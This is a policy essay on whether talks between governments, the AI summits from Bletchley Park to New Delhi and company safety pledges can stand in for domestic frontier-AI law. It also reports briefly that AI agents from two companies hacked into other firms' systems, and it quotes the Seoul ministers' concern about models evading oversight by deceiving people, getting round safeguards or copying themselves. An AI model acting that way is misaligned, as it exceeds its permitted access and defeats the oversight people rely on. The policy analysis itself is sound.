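# International dialogue on AI safety as a substitute for domestic regulation

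## What domestic regulation does and what talks between governments can do

International dialogue on AI safety consists of talks among governments, and people close to them, about the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The talks took a regular form in November 2023, when the British government brought ministers and company heads together at Bletchley Park. They have since spread to further summits, the United Nations, a network of government testing institutes and, in 2026, a dialogue between the United States and China. Over the same three years, several governments that host the leading developers, or have some power over them, have declined to pass binding safety laws. Some have adopted an acceleration policy, a deliberate choice to favour faster development and resist rules that might slow it. This raises the question of whether international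 talks can substitute for domestic regulation.

There are two decent reasons to think talks between governments might substitute for domestic regulation. First, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. The second reason is competition. The US and China both published AI action plans in July 2025, and Just Security's comparison of the two, *The AI Action Plans*, concluded that neither government wanted strong safety measures that competitors might ignore. An agreement between the rivals would ease that worry in a way that no national law can. But companies build frontier models, so an agreement between governments doesn't change how those models are trained until somebody obliges the developers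 to act differently.

### The four functions of a safety law

Domestic regulation means binding rules on AI developers, whether national, state or European, backed by inspection or penalties. These rules require developers to disclose information they would otherwise keep to themselves, such as safety test results or a serious incident during training. They set a standard for judging what developers disclose. They let an authority inspect, which for AI means getting access to the model and running independent tests on it. They also punish violations with fines, liability to the people harmed or orders to stop.

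These functions depend on one another. Disclosure gives no basis for finding a company's practices inadequate unless there is a standard to judge them against. Witnesses told the Commons committee that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Without inspection, regulators must take a developer's word that it meets a standard. Narayan (2026) made a similar point about the factory laws in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as Britain's AI minister. Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and in 1833 it created an inspectorate, at first with four men for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a country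 needs expert institutions as well as statutes. The inspectors also needed legal powers, because without the right of entry in that year's Factory Act they would have needed the mill owners' permission to go in.

The committee's report contains the fullest recent list of what a country lacks when it has experts but no statute. The ten gaps it identifies in British safeguards fall fairly neatly into four groups by function. Three concern disclosure: safety evidence before release, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Three concern standards: definitions of acceptable harm, controls on training and internal use, and safeguards for models that cannot be withdrawn once released. Two concern inspection: statutory access to models and independent verification of safety claims. The last two, the power to halt deployment and rules on liability, concern punishment or the threat of it.

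### What talks can yield

Talks between governments can produce five kinds of result: shared terms, shared evidence, pledges, notification and treaties.

Governments do not yet share a definition of the AI models they want to address. The leading bill in the US House of Representatives would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Trump administration sorts models by a classified test of their cyber capabilities. China's draft export controls, as described in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, would cover models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and "important data" in their training, or that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance and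 usage. Some divergence is natural because these rules serve different purposes, but a joint promise about "frontier models" would cover different systems in each country unless the negotiators first agreed on a definition.

Shared evidence comes from joint tests and from scientific reports that several governments accept, and a regulator can use it to decide where to set a standard. A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce as such. It can contain a standard, but inspection depends on the goodwill of whoever made the promise. Notification is a form of disclosure in which one government warns another of a dangerous event. A treaty is the most ambitious result that talks can have. It binds the states that ratify it and can provide for inspection and consequences. But a treaty on AI would usually require domestic regulation,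 because it would reach most developers only through the national laws that carry it out.

Much also depends on who takes part in the talks. In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, serving officials speak for their governments. Unofficial talks, or Track 2, are between scientists, former officials and other private individuals, who can speak freely because nothing they say is binding. Talks that also include serving officials are usually called Track 1.5.

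These meetings mostly produce soft law, meaning agreed norms, declarations and codes without legal force. The United States and China both signed the voluntary Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and a contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* took it as a precedent for common, apolitical standards. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched with AI companies on 4 December 2026, are among the softer examples. They call on developers and deployers to "share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but their backers did not design them to shape a future regulatory system, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported.

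A confidence-building measure is a narrower step, such as notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. The classic example, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, did not remove any missiles.

### Who has legislated by December 2026

The US federal government has no statute on the safety of frontier AI, and its policy since January 2025 has run against one. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order that month, and in December 2025 he directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to a chronology by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The closest thing to a federal safety regime is the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of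 cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to ask the government whether a model qualifies, give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help pick those partners. The order gives no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits (section 3(c)). Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press (2026) noted that the May draft and the final text both forbid such a system.

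Of the four functions, the order provides a little inspection, which is voluntary and centred on cyber capabilities. The threshold is secret, and in September a coalition of advocates was still asking Trump to publish the voluntary framework itself (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The order also provides a limited form of punishment by directing the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal law against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This applies after the offence and places no new safety duty on developers.

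On 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

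- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it gets into outside systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord resembles regulation in outline, but the companies write the standard themselves, in regular meetings. An auditor inspects them, but the government neither appoints the auditor nor prescribes a common method. Disclosures go to a committee of the company's own board. Trump called the text "morally binding", which concedes that no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets the accord as Washington formally adopting industry self-regulation in response to the summer's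 failures. The companies have since agreed to deadlines, which at least make a broken promise easier to notice. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, when the board committees should also have met.

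Congress could change federal policy. Democrats won both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and members of both parties support the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with the 10^26 threshold. The bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. On paper, it covers all four functions. But Trump remains president, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

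In the US, New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said at a panel in December that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, 2026). He had withdrawn a bill of his own earlier in the year and plans to bring it back. The federal government has tried to stop the states but has so far failed to do so by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the later attempts, which are an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. Pressure may still work without a statute. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker, notice-based law before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and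 the Justice Department were pursuing against it.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law but has not decided against one. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models and has a strong international reputation. The Commons committee stresses that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents. In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and ministers plan to amend a cyber security bill already before Parliament. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in the plans. The committee wants a full AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. The government also hopes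 to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to assemble what The National calls a regulatory coalition of the willing, so it may be seeking rules abroad before it has written its own.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine the provider. European governments also want growth, and *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift Over AI* (Scott, 2026) describes a Commission package of June 2026 to boost European chips and cloud computing. The EU is still a useful comparison, because if talks matter mainly by filling a legal gap, they should matter less where the gap is smaller.

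China has no single national AI statute, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted in November, but it does have binding rules. Chinese AI companies already work under strict content controls and a licensing regime; the June order denies American officials the use of licensing. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning commission, promised faster legislation, with safety standards for the whole life cycle of a model, and said that developers must disclose risks, incidents and security flaws. *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report of his remarks in Báo Mới, says companies would get transition periods and room for supervised trials. It is less clear how far the existing controls deal with dangerous capabilities. Just Security mentions that models are vetted for alignment with core socialist values, which is a different concern from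 whether a model can help somebody build a weapon.

"Unwilling to legislate" describes the White House well, but it fits the others loosely or not at all. Congress is divided, Britain is hesitating, China is drafting legislation, and the EU, California and New York have passed laws. Washington and London are therefore the best places to test the argument that talks compensate for missing law.

### Four meanings of "substitute"

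Talks between governments substitute for domestic regulation if they perform one of its functions in its absence, whether fully, partly or temporarily. People who say that talks substitute for law may mean quite different things, and evidence for one claim can count against another.

The strongest claim is that a country with good enough international arrangements needs no domestic statute. For this to hold, talks would have to deliver disclosure, a standard, inspection and punishment, and a government would have to accept limits in a treaty that it refuses to put in its own law. That looks unlikely given the American record. Scott reported that before the G7 summit of June 2026, Washington made clear that it opposed multilateral agreements that might undermine its industrial advantage. A government that dislikes safety rules because they slow its companies has the same reason to dislike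 them in a treaty. The best counterargument is that a treaty would slow its rival too, but this works only if each side can tell whether the other is complying.

A more modest claim is that talks replace part of what law does. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the US Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Biden administration set up this testing to mirror institutes in Europe. The European example therefore helped create a form of inspection in the United States, but no statute requires it and the center cannot compel developers to take part.

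Talks may instead be a stopgap until governments pass laws. On this view, a pledge gives them time to legislate and may serve as a first draft. The Accord, though a domestic agreement, shows that the same pledge can be treated as a step towards legislation or as a reason not to legislate. It mentions future "laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it and called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as if the job were done, as Basu reported the next day.

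The Commons committee holds that talks only complement law. It lists an international convention alongside targeted legislation, a duty to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights and criminal penalties for misuse, and says that each has limits on its own. If the committee is right, talks should achieve more where law already exists. For example, a government can reliably warn another about an incident only if the law requires its own developers to report incidents to it.

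### Five questions for any set of talks

Governments describe most meetings as a success, so communiqués are poor evidence of which of these claims is true. Five questions about results are a better guide.

1. Did it change what a developer must do? The word "must" is strict. A new legal duty counts in full, and a practice that a company would find costly to drop counts for something. Attribution is often the hard part, since a company that starts to publish safety tests after a summit may be responding to its customers, to a state law or to a pledge at home.

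2. Can compliance be checked? Somebody other than the developer has to be able to compare conduct with a known text. The June order does badly here, with its secret threshold and a framework that advocates were still asking to see three months later.

3. Did governments learn something they did not know? This is where voluntary methods ought to do best, because they need only access and skill. Access can vanish, however. The Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining new American models, and the British institute had resumed its tests by October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

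4. Did it survive a change of government or policy? American pre-release testing did outlast the Biden administration, under a new name for the body that runs it. Statutes have no guarantee of survival either, as Colorado found, so the fair comparison is with laws as they fare in practice.

5. Did it lead to law? A yes supports the claim that talks hold the place for law and weakens the claim that they replace it. Sequence alone proves little, because legislatures also respond to accidents and to voters. In one exit poll from November, which Crowell & Moring cite, 56 per cent of American voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Better evidence would be a statute that takes over the terms, thresholds or duties that governments had first worked out in talks.

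## The leaders' summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Leaders and ministers have met at four AI summits since November 2023, and each time most of them endorsed at least one joint text. These texts are all soft law, so their value as a substitute for regulation depends on what governments admitted about the danger, what they promised and whether they kept those promises. The first and the latest are the only texts that both the United States and China have endorsed.

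| Summit | Text | Who endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, on the first list | No | Yes |
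| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 86 countries and two international organisations at first, 91 endorsers later | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government limited the first summit to 100 people from about 30 countries, chosen for their more advanced AI capabilities, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

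The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the starkest warning of the series. The signatories said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they distinguished harm caused by human misuse from harm caused by failures of human control. They also admitted that the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what these models could do.

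The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrow systems that could cause similar harm. This definition changes as the technology advances, which suits a declaration but would make it much less useful in a statute, because a developer could not tell from it whether a particular model was covered. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is cruder, but a company can count its operations.

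The governments promised little about what would happen next. They resolved to cooperate, support an international network of research on frontier safety and meet again in 2024. They said that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The openness need only be "context-appropriate", a term the declaration leaves developers to interpret.

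In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories presented their talks as a way to inform domestic policy, not replace it. Half of their agenda was "building respective risk-based policies across our countries", and they accepted that these policies would differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. A government that cites Bletchley as a reason not to legislate is relying on a claim the signatories did not make.

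Practical work on testing went to a smaller group from the start. On the summit's second day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the governments that took part.

### Seoul, May 2024

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces with the summit's other texts. The leaders hardly mentioned severe danger. They referred to "the broad range of risks" and described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". They also called the next meeting, in France, the "AI Action Summit". They had dropped "safety" from the title more than five months before Americans voted Donald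 Trump back into office, so his administration's acceleration policy cannot have started the change of agenda.

The next day, ministers from a wider group of countries went much further and recognised two kinds of "severe risks". One comes from a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. The other comes from a model that can "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The new wording dropped "catastrophic" but was more useful to a regulator, because a tester can check whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon but has no direct way to check whether it is catastrophic.

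The ministers then planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody took precautions. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. Thresholds are central to any safety standard, so this was the closest the summits have come to drafting one. It was also the only promise in the series that combined a regulatory task with a deadline, which makes it unusually easy to check.

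As at Bletchley, the governments expected each country to make its own rules. The ministers recognised their role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" in their own jurisdictions and in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed there. China, Brazil and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley text but did not join this statement. The most precise description of severe risk in the summit series therefore lacks the support of China, one of the two countries that build most frontier models.

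The leaders also noted safety commitments that companies had made for the occasion, and declared an ambition to build a network of government testing institutes. An annex on scientific cooperation lists steps that governments "may" take together, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks and monitoring safety incidents. These steps provide for disclosure between governments, but the text gives no government the power to obtain the information from developers.

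### Paris, February 2025

France wanted a much bigger event. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came, including several dozen heads of state. CSIS observed that the larger scale made consensus harder to reach but helped France attract investment in its AI sector. The government announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

The signatories prioritised access to AI for poorer countries, its effects on work, its energy use and cooperation on governance. The version of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 signatories. Climate Action later counted 63, including 61 countries.

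The signatories no longer mentioned severe risk in their statement. They wanted AI to be "safe" in a list that also included "ethical" and "inclusive", and they gave one short paragraph to "Trust and Safety", in which they praised the two earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they called by that name were risks "to information integrity". They did not mention weapons, human oversight or the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to have ready, and they did not explain the omission in the statement. Caroli wrote that the concept of safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. This is slightly too strong, because the word still appears, but it is about right on the substance.

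The statement's practical results were a platform and incubator for public-interest AI and a network of observatories on jobs. It also welcomed an observatory on energy, but it required nothing of frontier model developers. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records the EU's endorsement as approval of an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign even this statement. The Law Gazette reported that the US declined to give its reasons, but according to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

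The best evidence of the American position is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he welcomed a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the summit's conversations. He said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (The Daily Signal, *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

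Vance called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI and not strangle it, but he said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also attacked the EU's laws on online content and data protection. A government that wants to accelerate AI can thus use international talks to discourage other governments from regulating, which is almost the reverse of using them as a substitute for domestic regulation. Vance left after speaking, according to the German broadcaster DW, so he missed the closing address, in which President Macron agreed about cutting red tape but argued that trustworthy AI needed regulation.

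By contrast, a British government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street denied any link with the American refusal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

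The British complaint has some merit. The Paris statement covered only civil uses of AI, as at previous summits, according to a note reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Governments at Bletchley and Seoul had still discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons within that limit. The main Paris statement left both subjects out, although the BBC reported that Britain signed a separate agreement on cybersecurity at the same summit. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which does not address national security either, so the content of the Paris statement is unlikely to be the whole reason Britain declined to sign it.

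That summer, a British minister repeated the official reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). She wrote that the government had a clear "ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but that legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". The main international forum had just failed to produce one, at least to Britain's satisfaction. If ministers really wanted a global approach before they legislated, the talks gave them a reason to wait, and Britain still has no frontier AI law.

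### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi summit was open to even more people, and some 300,000 attended. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by participants, described it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". It was the first summit in the series held in the Global South, and Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported a $200 billion boost alongside the declaration. Indian coverage presented the new agenda as an achievement. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that India had "widened the lens" from frontier risks and guardrails to development.

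The New Delhi declaration has by far the most endorsers. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported an initial total of 86 countries and two international organisations, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined afterwards. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. These governments have little in common, but they could all endorse the declaration because it commits them to very little.

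The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. The nearest passage, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", closely resembles a sentence from Bletchley. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of actions to address them was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important", with no mention of actions.

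The rest of the passage supports "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. It also recognises a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country may use. This might help a regulator with few staff. But "voluntary" appears ten times in the short declaration, and in most cases the endorsers only "take note" of a charter, platform or set of principles that others drew up. No government repeated the Bletchley signatories' promise to make domestic policy in response to dangerous capabilities.

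Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, led the American delegation, which included senior officials from the State and Commerce departments. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the American priorities in its title. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local because it has to serve particular people, and he warned against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He singled out the UN's new dialogue on AI for its "general atmosphere of fear". He spent most of the speech offering help with buying American technology, including new sources of finance and a corps of technical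 volunteers.

If AI governance must be local, safety rules would most naturally belong in domestic law. Kratsios said that regulatory and other frameworks were necessary to earn the public's trust, and that the administration wanted to help legislators write a national one. Its aims would be to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers, families and communities, but they did not include addressing dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, then, the administration rejected international governance in favour of national rules but proposed no national rule on the risks that the Seoul ministers had described. Its June executive order addressed cyber capabilities, but through voluntary testing.

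Whether the United States signs a summit declaration is also a poor guide to its views. It refused to sign in Paris, even though Vance accepted the idea of international regimes in his speech, and it endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, where Kratsios rejected global governance.

### Whether the wider agenda kept Washington in the room

On one view, the hosts made a sensible trade over these three years. They gave up language that a government intent on accelerating AI could not accept, and kept that government in talks where it might agree to more later. Brookings offers the best support for this view, pointing out that the United States endorsed the New Delhi text after staying out of the Paris one, and did so while the administration was withdrawing from several multilateral bodies. Brookings writes that this "might reveal some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", even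 if Washington rejects binding rules and new institutions.

A broader forum has other benefits. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thought it good for the world that people not see AI only as a race between the US and China. In *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, he told NBC News that India was the player rejecting that view most confidently. Most of the endorsing countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so the early summits may have seemed to them to deal with somebody else's problem. Brookings attributed the change of agenda to a widespread wish to share in AI and a fear of being left out.

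However, the sequence of texts fits the idea of a trade badly. The Paris statement had already dropped severe risk, and the United States still refused to sign it. The New Delhi declaration differs from it mostly in other ways. The Paris statement referred to human rights, gender equality and the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel. The New Delhi declaration omits all of these and adds a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty" and assurances that everything is voluntary. These changes match the objections that CSIS reported. The United States never published its reasons, but it seems to have signed because the text was less multilateral, not because it said less about safety. If so, it might also have accepted a short, voluntary text on severe risk that respected national sovereignty, though nobody appears to have tested this.

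Kratsios welcomed the summits' move from safety to action to impact but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic". The signature did not make the United States more open to firmer commitments, as Washington's stance before the G7 summit four months later showed. The United States had also never stopped attending the summits, and it sent its vice president to the one whose text it rejected.

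The opposing view is that the widening left the forum without substance. Critics were already saying so after Paris. CSIS reported extreme disappointment among civil society groups that had been enthusiastic about Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials were considering a request to end the summits and concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* described much the same change but welcomed it, praising Vance for having "reset the global dialogue".

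This view fits the declarations better than it fits the gatherings around them. In Paris, CSIS found lively discussion of loss of human control at some of the roughly 100 side events, though far from the main stage. In New Delhi, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, and specialists discussed how to test models that had become too capable for existing benchmarks. Brookings concluded that safety persists as a practical matter of testing and standards. The summits still bring safety researchers and officials together, but leaders are no longer willing to sign a description of the danger, and they no longer promise to act on it at home.

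On balance the second view is stronger, at least for anyone hoping that the summits will partly substitute for law. The US government has the most influence over frontier developers, so its participation is valuable if it leads to the US accepting a standard or sharing information, and the New Delhi text achieves neither. A forum that had kept Seoul's agenda might well have lost the American signature, but it might have kept Britain's, given Britain's complaint in Paris, and it would have had thresholds to show legislatures in Europe and elsewhere. Without the US and China, though, those thresholds would have applied directly to few frontier developers.

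None of the five texts changed what a developer must do, and only Seoul's plan for thresholds was specific enough for an outsider to check. That plan was also the summits' clearest way to influence legislation, because a parliament could have copied an agreed threshold into a statute. The summits continued after changes of government in London in 2024 and in Washington in 2025. Both new governments endorsed the latest declaration, but it does not include the description of severe risk that the earlier governments had agreed on.

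### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, at Geneva's Palexpo centre, next to the annual AI for Good meeting of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. President Guy Parmelin made the offer in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss government has since appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run the preparations and plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on the event, ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported in August.

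The word "safe" is back on the programme for the 2027 Geneva summit. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. That wording refers to use, but the dangers that the Seoul ministers described can arise earlier, while a company is still developing a model. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the threats that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti named in July were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. He also wanted governance to be "operational" and to connect rules more closely with science and technology.

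Switzerland wants to establish what Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) calls "stable and effective processes" for global discussion of AI governance, an aim that earlier hosts did not stress. So far each host has chosen a new theme, and nobody has been responsible for finishing what the previous summit began. A small permanent staff could at least have followed up on the thresholds in Paris.

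## Safety promises that companies made at intergovernmental forums

The day before ministers in Seoul announced their plan for common risk thresholds, sixteen AI companies promised to set their own. No later summit text contains the ministers' thresholds, so the companies' promises are the closest the summits have come to a safety standard for frontier AI. They are also the most direct attempt so far to get developers to do voluntarily what a statute would require.

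### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the signatories included most leading American developers, Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

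Each of the original signatories promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would manage severe risks, before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments. Each company had to state the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples. Outsiders could reasonably expect a clear test, because the signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

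The company then had to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, for example by changing how the model behaves or by protecting the weights of unreleased models (their learned numbers, which a thief could copy and run). It also had to say what it would do if a model reached a threshold. The signatories promised to continue developing or deploying a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

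The commitments are demanding for a voluntary text. They cover development as well as release, and a legislature could copy much of them. But the companies kept control of every important judgement. Each one chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and decides how much risk remains. It may withhold sensitive commercial information and share it with its home government only "as appropriate". It must explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check its work, so a company that allows no outside checks can comply by saying so. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they published their reasons.

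The commitments provide two of the four functions of a safety law, a standard and some disclosure. They leave inspection to the companies and set no penalties. The signatories agreed that their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements their home governments had joined, but the summits produced no agreed thresholds.

Some who welcomed the commitments expected laws to follow. In the British announcement, Yoshua Bengio said that the promises would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped they would lay a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the British technology ministry, when asked about mandatory rules, answered that the agreements "speak for themselves". There was already some reason for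 doubt, because Politico had reported the month before that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had not yet given the British institute the access they had promised.

### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

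| Position in December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Had not published one | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Unclear | IBM, Samsung Electronics | |

The names in the second row come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of these documents. The study does not list IBM and Samsung as missing, but METR does not list them as having published a framework.

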